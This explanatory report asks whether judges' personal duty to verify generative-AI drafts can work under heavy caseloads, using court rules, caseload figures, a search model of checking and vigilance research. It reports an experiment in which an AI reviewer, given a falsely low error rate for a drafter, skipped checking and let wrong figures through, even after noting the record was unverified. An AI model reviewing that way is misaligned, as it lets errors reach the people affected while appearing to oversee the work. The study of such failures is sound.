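# Can a personal duty to verify AI output work under heavy adjudication caseloads?

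## What does a duty to verify AI output require, and of whom?

Courts and government agencies in several countries now let the people who decide individual cases use generative AI, software that writes text in answer to a request. They usually require a named person to check the output before relying on it, signing it or filing it. This duty to verify falls on adjudicators, meaning anyone who decides individual cases under law, such as a federal judge or an asylum caseworker. Lawyers who appear before them have a parallel duty. Many adjudicators handle hundreds or thousands of cases a year, so it matters how much checking the duty requires and where the time for it comes from.

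Suppose a judge in a crowded state court has a hundred cases to hear in a three-hour morning session, an average of less than two minutes each. Between cases, a clerk hands the judge a draft ruling on a tenant's request to reopen an eviction judgment, which the court entered after the tenant missed a hearing. An AI tool wrote the three-page draft after processing the case file. The draft recounts the history of the case, cites four earlier decisions and ends with a line for the judge's signature.

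The tenant is invented, but the list is realistic. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panelists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described judges managing more than 100 cases on some mornings, with three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer.

### Four kinds of error

The tool in the example did legal research, summarized a file and drafted a decision. Judges already use AI for similar work. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges trying it for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings; one magistrate judge used a tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. Because the software works by predicting which words are likely to come next, it can produce hallucinations, which are invented content presented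 as fact. A reviewer of the tenant's draft needs to look for four kinds of error.

The draft may cite a case that does not exist. An existence check confirms that a cited case, statute or quotation is real, and it requires a search in a legal database because an invented citation has the same form as a real one. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists warning signs for judges in England and Wales, including unfamiliar case names, American spelling and a chatbot's refusal message left in the text. A draft with none of these signs can still contain invented citations.

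A draft may cite a real case for something the court did not hold. Catching this error takes a support check, in which the reviewer reads enough of the source to see whether it backs the claim. *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (Browning, 2025) recounts *Kruse v. Karlen*, a 2024 Missouri appeal in which a party without a lawyer filed a brief citing 24 cases, 22 of them fictitious. The other two were real and would have passed an existence check, but the court found that they did not stand for what the brief claimed.

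The draft may also misstate the facts of the case. It might date the delivery of the court papers to March when the process server's sworn statement gives May, and a reader can catch the error only by checking the file.

Finally, the draft may leave something out. For example, it may not mention a letter in the file in which the tenant explains that they were in hospital on the day of the hearing. Every statement and citation in the draft could still be correct, so checking them would not reveal the omission. The reviewer would notice it only by knowing the file or the law independently of the draft.

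Reviewers cannot reliably find any of these errors by reading the document alone. A careful reader may notice two paragraphs that contradict each other or a rule of law that sounds wrong, but this depends partly on luck. Omissions are harder to find than false citations, because a reviewer can look up a cited authority but nothing in the document shows what was left out. The UK guidance defines hallucination to include invented authorities, misleading statements of law and factual errors. The definition does not list omissions, although the guidance does warn that output may be incomplete.

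### What the rules require

Six sets of rules fairly represent how institutions word the duty. The US federal judiciary circulated interim guidance to its judges and staff on July 31, 2025. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying Reuters, the judiciary never published the text. Outsiders know it through a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley from the director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025). The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the state's judges and court employees. For the immigration courts, which are part of the US Justice Department, the acting director of the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) issued memo PM 25-40, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings* (Owen, 2025).

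Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024, applies to lawyers. Browning and Brescia reprint it in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. The remaining texts are the UK guidance and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

| Rule | Who must check | What they check | How thoroughly | Time or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
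| US federal interim guidance, July 2025 | Judges, chambers staff, other users | All AI output | "Review and independently verify", as a recommendation | None mentioned in the letter |
| New York courts' policy, October 2025 | Every user, judge or employee | All AI content | "Thoroughly review"; confirm that nothing is fabricated | Compulsory training only |
| UK judicial guidance, October 2025 | Judicial office holders and their staff | Any information from an AI tool | Before any use; judges must also read the underlying documents | None |
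| Immigration courts' PM 25-40, August 2025 | Adjudicators | Citations and information in decisions and filings | Be "vigilant" | None |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512, July 2024 | Lawyers | Output they rely on or submit | An "appropriate degree", depending on tool and task | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People whom the deploying body assigns | High-risk systems and their output | Enough to understand, question and override | Training and "necessary support", under Article 26 |

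The wording of the duty varies in force. New York and the UK judiciary use "must". The US federal judiciary, according to its director, "recommends" verification and offers "general, non-technical suggestions". Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, a Texas federal judge told Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). The UK judiciary took a firmer line in October 2026 with the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which leaves the 2025 guidance in place. The statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026).

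Unlike the others, PM 25-40 mostly concerns other people's AI use, chiefly in lawyers' filings. Owen told adjudicators to watch for false citations in those filings and in their own decisions, and to report offenders. When the memo was written, a May 2025 notice already barred unauthorized AI services on the agency's equipment. In a footnote, Owen anticipates that the agency will approve some tool, and warns that an adjudicator who uses AI improperly may face discipline. The memo prescribes no method of checking, even though Owen describes the agency as the federal government's largest administrative court system by case volume and "particularly susceptible" to problems with AI.

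Of these rules, the UK judges' and the American lawyers' differ most sharply in how much checking they require. Judges in the UK "must always read the underlying documents", even when they have a summary. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who has an AI tool summarize a large set of contracts need not read them all, provided the lawyer has first tested the tool on a smaller batch, compared its summaries with the originals and found them accurate. Reading the whole file would turn up the tenant's hospital letter, but it takes up most of the time the summary was supposed to save. Testing on a sample preserves that saving and will reveal errors the tool makes often, but it will probably miss an error that occurs once in several hundred documents.

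New York's policy contains the same tension within a single paragraph. The court system says summarizing may be among AI's most valuable uses because a person would need far longer to read the full material. Yet staff must check a summary against the original if colleagues will rely on it or the public will see it. That requirement doesn't cover a judge who keeps the summary for private use, but the general duty to review AI content thoroughly still applies.

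The EU starts by regulating the AI system rather than the person who signs the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Article 26 requires the body using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

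High-risk uses under Annex III of the Act include helping judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and examining asylum applications. These rules may not apply when a judge consults a general-purpose chatbot, because the classification depends on the use the maker intended for the system.

None of this applies yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the Annex III rules to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mostly delayed the rules and changed little of substance. The technical standards that would specify how to comply are also late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

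No published text among the six sets a minimum time per case, limits caseloads or adds staff. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 comes closest, but the Act does not specify how much time or how many staff that means. New York does require training before anyone uses a tool. This seems to be rare, since the National Center for State Courts told Law360 in June 2026 that it knew of no state court system that specifically mandated AI training for judicial officers, apparently overlooking New York. In the passage on judges' ultimate responsibility for what they write, the New York policy also repeats the existing rule that they dispose of cases "promptly, efficiently and fairly", but it does not explain how to reconcile promptness with thorough review. In the UK, pilot projects tested how much human checking the tools need, according to Rose.

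### Answering for errors and stopping them

A duty to verify can settle who must explain an error, correct it and bear the consequences. Separately, it can stop the error before it does harm. Suppose the judge signs the draft ruling in the tenant's case, the eviction goes ahead, and a month later a legal aid lawyer discovers that one of the four cases cited does not exist. The judge withdraws the ruling and apologizes. The duty made it clear that the judge was responsible, but it did not keep the tenant from losing the apartment.

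Opinion 512 separates responsibility from checking more clearly than the judicial rules do. The ethics committee lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but it holds the lawyer "fully responsible" whatever level of review the lawyer selects. Responsibility therefore cannot serve as a measure of the checking.

Whether a duty to verify holds people accountable and whether it prevents errors therefore require separate evidence. Two federal judges withdrew error-ridden orders in July 2025 and later explained themselves to the Senate, which shows that judges can be held to account, but the orders had already been issued. Likewise, when a court sanctions a lawyer for a fictitious citation, it shows that it can identify the person responsible, but also that the citation made it into a filing. An absence of complaints also proves little, because people can only complain about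 errors that someone has noticed. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts told Grassley that it does not systematically track, nationally, incidents in which judges have acted over suspected AI use in filings.

Two rates measure how well the duty stops errors. The catch rate is the share of draft errors that the reviewer finds. The escape rate is the share of all drafts that still contain an error after review. If 5 drafts in 100 contain one error each and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, the escape rate is 5% × 20%, or 1%, which means 100 faulty decisions in 10,000.

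The escape rate can also improve while the catch rate gets worse. If the same reviewer gets a better tool, with an error in only 1 draft in 100, and the catch rate falls to 40%, the escape rate drops to 0.6%. That is a real improvement, but the reviewer now misses most of the errors. A court that counted only faulty decisions would credit the reviewer for the software's improvement. No published text among the six sets a target for either rate.

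### Can the signer hand the checking to someone else?

In *Just Delete It?*, the Florida workers' compensation judge David Langham (2025) takes the strictest view of who must verify AI output. Langham was writing about the two withdrawn federal orders, after which one of the judges, Henry Wingate, required a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reached him. Langham doubts that this counts as verification, because having one clerk check another's work is probably not compatible with the signer's personal professional responsibility. Langham also considers it irrational to ask a second AI to check the first when both hallucinate. In Langham's view, the signer may delegate "some of the work" but must do the verifying personally. Courts would not excuse a lawyer who blamed a paralegal, and Langham sees no reason to treat judges more leniently.

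Langham's rule is hard to fault on who is responsible for errors, but it is weaker on how to prevent them. Wingate remains fully responsible after adding a second clerk, and Langham points out that the public never learned the names of the clerk and the intern behind the two orders. But even an imperfect second reader can catch some of what the judge would miss, provided the two do not overlook the same things. Checking that a cited case exists requires only a database of real cases, not an AI tool that can hallucinate. Langham's rule also assumes that signers will do the work. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that judges who delegate much of their work to clerks will not perform these checks, and advises litigants to check any adverse decision themselves. If that prediction is right, the losing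 party will have to do the checking after the ruling has issued.

There is still a good case for making the duty personal. A personal duty is simple and fits what courts already do. A lawyer's signature on a New York filing has long certified that the paper contains no false factual claims or frivolous arguments, and judges have always answered for drafts their clerks wrote. A court can also impose the duty by memo, without waiting for a budget or a standards body.

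A duty tied to the signer also covers any tool, including one that nobody has reviewed yet. New York's approved list names products running GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and the court system warns that approval means only that a product is technologically safe, which leaves open whether it suits a given task. Its advisory committee noted in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) that judges and staff were already using AI and that developers were building it into everyday software. A rule tied to particular products would always lag behind the tools in use.

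Holding the judge responsible also matters to the parties. UK judges do not generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, and the US federal guidance leaves disclosure for the user to consider, so a litigant may never learn that AI had a part in the ruling. But the litigant does know the judge's name, and so can appeal the ruling or complain about the judge. Browning, a retired Texas appellate judge, wants ultimate responsibility to stay with the "flesh-and-blood judge" for a different reason. Browning argues that no AI tool can replicate human qualities such as legal reasoning, empathy and a regard for fairness. The judge may also be best placed to catch the errors that matter most. Someone who has heard the tenant speak in court is more likely than any outside checker to notice that the draft leaves out the hospital stay.

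## How long does checking take, and how long does an adjudicator have?

The judge in the invented eviction case had less than two minutes. Real judges in two large US systems have more time. Estimates based on official figures are about an hour and a half per case in the immigration courts and about four hours in Social Security hearings.

### Hours per case

Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone and whether that person qualifies for asylum. EOIR (2026) announced that they completed nearly 974,000 cases in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, the most in the agency's history. EOIR's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026) lists 753 permanent judges for that year, an average of about 1,293 cases per judge. A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has 2,000 hours, or about 93 minutes per completed case.

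This estimate is rough and probably too high. The agency hired 312 permanent judges during the year, but all except 11 arrived after December 2025. At the end of that month it had 557 judges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026). With 557 judges all year, the average would drop to 69 minutes. Adding the 36 temporary judges serving in September 2026 to the 753 would raise the original estimate to 97 minutes.

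The trend is clearer than the exact figure. EOIR's *Pending Cases, New Cases, and Total Completions* (2025) gives completions for earlier years, and the same division by year-end headcount produces this table:

| Fiscal year | Cases completed | Permanent judges | Cases per judge | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 163,072 | 338 | 482 | 4 h 9 min |
| 2024 | 704,514 | 735 | 959 | 2 h 5 min |
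| 2026 | about 974,000 | 753 | 1,293 | 1 h 33 min |

Those minutes have to cover everything a judge does, including holding hearings, reading evidence, ruling on motions and working on cases that will finish in a later year. Judges also held 75,210 bond hearings in fiscal 2026, according to TRAC (2026), a Syracuse University project that analyzes immigration court records. TRAC counted 3,037,800 pending cases at the end of September, or about 4,000 for each permanent judge.

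The time per case varies widely around the average. Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman (2026), in *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders*, describe "mega" days, on which a judge has more than 50 cases scheduled. Immigration courts held more than 1,300 of these sessions in June 2026, nearly three times as many as in June 2025. One judge in Utah had 159 cases on a single day, or about three minutes each over eight hours. In a Texas courtroom with about 90 cases scheduled, most took less than five minutes. The sessions are preliminary, but they can end a case because judges order the deportation of people who fail to appear. By June, 40% of people were missing their hearings. These orders take little time, so a contested case probably gets more than the average of 93 minutes.

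It may still not get enough. One man in the Texas courtroom had submitted more than 1,500 pages of evidence for his asylum claim. A judge who spent the entire 93 minutes reading them would have less than four seconds per page. A judge on that schedule could not follow the UK rule of always reading the underlying documents. EOIR told the two reporters that its judges were resolving cases faster while still handling them fairly and lawfully, and that delay harms immigrants who have valid claims. The point about delay matters because an extra hour spent checking one file makes someone else wait an hour longer.

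Judges also have fewer staff to help with checking. By February 2026 the agency had lost over 400 legal assistants, attorney advisers and legal administrative specialists, according to OPB's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026).

Social Security judges, who hear appeals over disability and other benefits, have more time. From October 2025 through July 2026, an average of 875 available judges disposed of 347,358 cases in 208 working days, according to SSA's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026). That is 1.91 cases per judge per day, or about 4.2 hours per case. The time per case fell from 5.1 hours in October to 3.9 in July. At the end of July, 362,272 cases were pending, about 393 for every judge on duty. The hearing offices also logged 569,461 hours of overtime, roughly 1.6 hours per closed case, so estimates based on the ordinary working day understate the labor involved.

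When an immigration judge misses an error, the usual remedy is an appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, but these appeals have become very slow. The board completed nearly 46,400 appeals in fiscal 2026, its highest total in 20 years, yet ended the year with 325,774 pending, up 61% (Soto, 2026, *Surge in U.S. Immigration Backlog*). Clearing them at that rate would take seven years even if nobody filed another appeal. In 2016 the backlog amounted to about one year's work, based on the counts in EOIR's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026).

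### Checking as a search

An adjudicator has to check an AI draft within these hours. The time this takes depends on how long an error takes to find. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, treats checking as a search.

Suppose a draft contains one error, and the reviewer has no idea where it is. In every minute of checking, the reviewer has the same chance of coming across it, as long as it is still there to be found. The chance of having found it after V minutes is then

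1 − e^(−V/κ)

where e is the constant 2.718 and κ, the Greek letter kappa, is the average time needed to find an error that is present. This is the catch rate. If q is the share of drafts that contain an error, the escape rate is q × e^(−V/κ).

Take κ as 5 minutes and q as 10%. Both numbers are illustrative.

| Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Escape rate | Faulty decisions in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
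| 0 | 0% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 33% | 6.7% | 670 |
| 5 | 63% | 3.7% | 368 |
| 11.5 | 90% | 1% | 100 |
| 23 | 99% | 0.1% | 10 |

Returns diminish quickly. The first 11.5 minutes prevent 900 faulty decisions, while the next 11.5 prevent only 90.

A Social Security judge has about four hours per case, so 11.5 minutes of checking would take less than 5% of that time. An immigration judge who spent 11.5 minutes on each of 1,293 cases would need 248 hours a year, or 31 working days. That would be a serious burden, but perhaps bearable if the tool saved more time than the checking took. An eviction judge who spent the whole two minutes on checking would have no time left to hear the tenant and would catch a third of the errors.

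These estimates are sensitive to κ, which varies by type of error. An existence check is fairly quick, but κ could easily be 20 minutes for errors that only a support check reveals. Reaching a 1% escape rate would then take 46 minutes, about half the time an immigration judge has for the entire case.

Omissions are worse. If a fifth of the faulty drafts left out something that appears only in the case file, like the tenant's hospital letter, 2% of all drafts would stay faulty however long the reviewer spent on the draft and its cited sources. After 11.5 minutes, the escape rate would be 2.8%, compared with 1% in the simple model.

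### When checking stops paying

So far the reviewer has checked for a fixed time. Lijo also works out how long it makes sense to keep checking. R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds, and c is the number of minutes lost to an error the reviewer misses, whoever loses them.

In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is roughly q/κ, which combines the chance that the draft contains one with the rate at which the reviewer would come across it. Finding it saves c − R minutes, since the reviewer pays for the repair and avoids the larger cost later. The first minute is therefore worth spending only if (q/κ) × (c − R) is greater than 1. Rearranged, this says that q must be greater than

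κ/(c − R)

Below that error rate, checking takes more time than it saves. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, meaning that an escaped error takes ten hours to undo, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

A tool that errs in 10% of drafts is far above the threshold, so the reviewer should check until the escape rate falls to 0.85%, after which another minute of checking is not worth the time. Reaching that point takes κ ln(q/threshold), which here is 12.3 minutes.

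The result depends heavily on whose time is counted. Suppose an escaped error still takes up 600 minutes in total, but only 60 of them are the reviewer's. For a reviewer who counts only those 60, the threshold becomes 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. Checking a tool that gets one draft in ten wrong then no longer saves the reviewer time. If the reviewer stops checking, all 1,000 faulty decisions in 10,000 go out, compared with 85 when the reviewer counts all 600 minutes.

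That gap is realistic. In the eviction case, a legal aid lawyer might spend days getting the judgment reopened, while the judge writes a short order withdrawing the ruling. An immigrant may wait years for the Board of Immigration Appeals. Judges also have reasons to care besides their own time, such as conscience, reputation and the prospect of reversal, and a sanction adds another. In the model, each of these raises the share of c that the reviewer feels.

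A heavy caseload has the opposite effect because it makes each minute of a judge's time more valuable. If a court with a long queue treats a minute of a judge's time as worth two minutes of anyone else's, a missed error that takes up 600 minutes of other people's time is worth only 300 minutes of the judge's. The threshold roughly doubles, to 1.7%. A conscientious judge with a heavy caseload therefore has a reason to check less than an equally conscientious judge with a light one, even if a rule requires both to review "thoroughly".

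In the model, a better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate as long as the error rate stays above the threshold. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a reviewer who weighs the full 600 minutes will cut checking from 12.3 minutes to 4.3, and the escape rate will remain at 0.85%. Fewer errors escape only once the tool is good enough that the reviewer stops checking altogether. A court that wants fewer faulty decisions before then has to make errors matter more to the reviewer or make them quicker to find, perhaps with software that displays the relevant passage of each source.

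All of this assumes that reviewers know how reliable the tool is. A reviewer who underestimates its error rate tenfold, expecting errors in 1% of drafts when the true figure is 10%, will check for less than a minute and let errors through in 8.5% of drafts. By Lijo's calculation, this reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 once the extra errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes only 7 minutes, so an adjudicator who has to guess is much safer trusting the tool too little than too much.

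### Finding out the error rate

Instead of guessing a tool's error rate, a court can audit it by thoroughly checking a batch of drafts. If the court finds no errors, it can put an upper limit on the rate, but that limit falls slowly as the batch grows. Fifty clean drafts show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 6%. To show that it is below 0.85%, the court would need 352 clean drafts, all of the same kind of task, which is more than a quarter of an immigration judge's yearly caseload. Opinion 512 doesn't specify how many documents lawyers should use to test a tool, and this arithmetic suggests that an informal test on a few dozen would provide little information about uncommon but serious errors.

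Judges who use the same tool for the same purpose could share one audit, but the court would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the underlying model, which happens often. The court also can't rely on an error rate measured on a different kind of work. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote 140 short financial briefs with no wrong figures, which shows at most that its error rate on that task is below 2.1%. The task was to take figures from company filings and calculate a margin. There is much more room for mistakes in saying what a court held or which facts in a file matter.

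### How far the model has support

B. O. Koopman developed this mathematics for the US Navy in the 1940s to describe how observers find a target, and extended it in 1957 to where to direct search effort. Lijo presents the formulas as a special case of Koopman's and adds the application to AI drafts.

Lijo tested part of the model by having an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check briefs that each contained nine figures about three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

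When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them, and it switched from none to all near the break-even point rather than increasing its checking gradually. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, and at 10% or more it checked every line in every review.

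Lijo then told the reviewer that a drafter with a 30% error rate was wrong only 3% of the time. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Whenever it looked at a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so the failures came entirely from not looking. A warning to treat the stated track record as unverified made no significant difference. In most of the reviews with that warning, the reviewer noted that the track record was unverified and then checked nothing.

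The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The AI reviewer's instructions listed the costs, and it calculated from them, whereas no judge is given such figures for errors. The most important claim here, that a better tool leaves the escape rate unchanged, also remains untested. Nine lookups revealed every planted error, so nothing escaped when the reviewer checked fully. A judge looking for a missing fact in a long file could miss it even after a full check.

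The formulas also rest on assumptions that a court file will often break. They assume that a draft has only one error, that the reviewer raises no false alarms, and that the chance of finding the error stays constant from minute to minute. If that chance rises or falls, the formula for checking time no longer holds, but a reviewer who overrates the tool still never checks more or catches more than one who judges it correctly. The model is best used to see the direction of each pressure's effect, and a court should not use it to set the number of minutes in a judge's schedule.

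### Does checking cancel the time saved?

If every AI draft needs a thorough check, a court may gain nothing by using one. Yuvaraj (2025) makes this argument about lawyers in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. Yuvaraj argues that because AI tools have no reliable connection to reality and lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to the court, any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. The argument is mainly normative and draws on cases in Australia and elsewhere in which courts reprimanded lawyers for inaccurate AI-generated material.

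Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner's reply, objects that lawyers have always verified other people's work, from junior colleagues' memos to expert reports. It argues that editing a decent draft, even with checking included, is faster than starting from a blank page, and that firms may still find AI useful for other tasks if it is poor at legal research. It also objects, fairly, that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion studies to show that checking cancels out the time AI saves, but the reply itself offers little measurement beyond a link to one study of law firms.

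The two sides also disagree about how often the tools are wrong. The critic says Yuvaraj relies on outdated hallucination studies and overlooks newer designs, in which the software retrieves real documents before it writes. One company, Legal Genius, claims to have eliminated hallucinations this way. A reader commenting on the reply says that retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations, and that AI's omissions are as much of a burden as what it adds. The exchange contains no measured error rate for any current product, so it does not establish what value of q a court should assume.

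The same commenter makes a good point that a search for a fictitious case has no natural end. A lawyer checking a real citation can stop on finding it, but a lawyer checking a fictitious one has to decide when failing to find it is proof enough. Ordinary research seldom involves this extra work because it starts from real cases. The commenter still thinks the paradox holds in many situations but not all, which is fairly close to the critic's view that the value depends on the task.

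Measurements from other professions support that view. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from real professional tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished one. Lijo points out that if experts review everything, even a perfect tool can make them at most about 3.7 times faster. With GPT-5, a 2025 model whose drafts were often not good enough, the speedup fell to 1.12 times if the expert had to redo each failed draft from scratch.

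Skipping the check can save time at first but lose more later, when errors have to be corrected. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results Lijo reanalyzes, gave business consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. A newer model might well solve that problem, but the same calculation applies wherever a tool saves time and adds errors, and most wrongful evictions and deportations take longer than 47 minutes to undo.

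Checking adds less to an adjudicator's work when it overlaps with deciding. A Social Security judge who has read the medical file and questioned the claimant already knows most of what is needed to check a draft of the facts, so κ is small and a tool that writes up the decision could save significant time. But if an immigration judge asks for a summary of 1,500 unread pages, a check thorough enough to catch an omission would use up the hours the summary saved.

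## Can a person keep noticing errors that are rare?

Lijo's search model assumes that a reviewer's chance of spotting an error stays the same from minute to minute and does not depend on how common errors are. Psychologists have tested both assumptions since the 1940s, and neither has held up well. But most of their subjects watched dials, searched pictures or read X-rays, so the results may not fully apply to a judge checking a draft ruling.

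### Attention over a long watch

Britain's Royal Air Force suspected that radar operators became worse at watching their screens over time, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Within half an hour their detection had fallen by about 10%, and it kept falling, though more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Shorter work periods, breaks and feedback all improved performance, as did amphetamines in the short term.

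There are two main explanations. The overload account is that watching for an occasional signal is hard work that drains limited mental resources. The underload account is that the work is so dull that people's minds wander.

Researchers vary how demanding the task is to test whether the decline happens because watching drains people or because it bores them. If watching drains people, a harder task should make the decline steeper, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the theories, cites experiments in which it did. If boredom is the cause, an easier task should make the decline steeper. In support of this, *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a paper on brain stimulation, cites evidence that people who report more mindlessness do worse when targets are infrequent. Early boredom theories could not explain why people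 find such a dull task tiring and stressful, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, but later versions based on mind-wandering can.

The disagreement matters to a court that wants to keep its reviewers alert, because mentally tired reviewers need shorter sessions, while bored ones need a more engaging way to check.

### Do judges tire in the same way?

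The best-known evidence about tired judges comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined more than 1,000 decisions that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and returned to 65% after a food break. The researchers cautiously suggested mental depletion as a cause. Many legal writers have since cited the result less cautiously, sometimes to argue for using AI in court.

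The order of the cases offers a more ordinary explanation. Collins quotes a reply by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*. They examined the original data and 227 decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed lawyers, officials and a judge on the parole panel. They learned that the board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before it takes a break. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually go last, and they win parole 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers.

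That gap is too small to account for a fall from 65% to almost nothing, but timing could explain much of the rest. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that favorable rulings take longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will therefore end most sessions on a quick refusal. In Glöckner's simulation, a rational judge who planned this way produced a drop of similar size. Glöckner concludes that the original study overestimated the effect, but a smaller effect is still possible.

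Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about how well judges check for errors. Danziger and colleagues counted how often prisoners won but did not measure which rulings were mistaken. A judge could become stricter before lunch without becoming worse at spotting a false citation.

### Watching a machine while doing other work

An adjudicator who reviews AI drafts has a different job from Mackworth's watchers, because the machine does most of the work and the person has to step in when it fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people did a job of this kind. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction that the system missed. In one condition the system's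 reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and in the other it switched between the two every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people doing several tasks at once were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When people only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or varied. Boredom cannot easily explain the missed failures, since the people with the least to do performed well. More probably, people with several tasks stopped watching the one that seemed to be under control.

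A judge with a drafting tool is in a similar position. The tool is likely to perform about equally well from day to day, and the judge also has parties to hear and other cases to get through. If the result carries over, a judge should catch more errors in an hour set aside purely for checking than in an hour of checking spread between hearings. The size of the benefit is unknown, because a half-hour flight simulation differs greatly from court work.

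### Why people miss rare things

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, a rise called the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Their 20 participants looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The one change was that ten of the participants had a key that let them reverse their previous answer.

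People might miss more targets because they see them less clearly, or because they want more evidence before saying "yes". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing such decisions, separates these causes with two formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of targets that a person reports, and F is the share of pictures without a target in which the person reports one. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the person is to report a target.

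Fleck and Mitroff's averages give these values:

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c | Tools missed with the correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

All columns except the last describe the ten people without the key. They missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. Their sensitivity hardly changed, but they became more willing to say "nothing there".

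This is the usual result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

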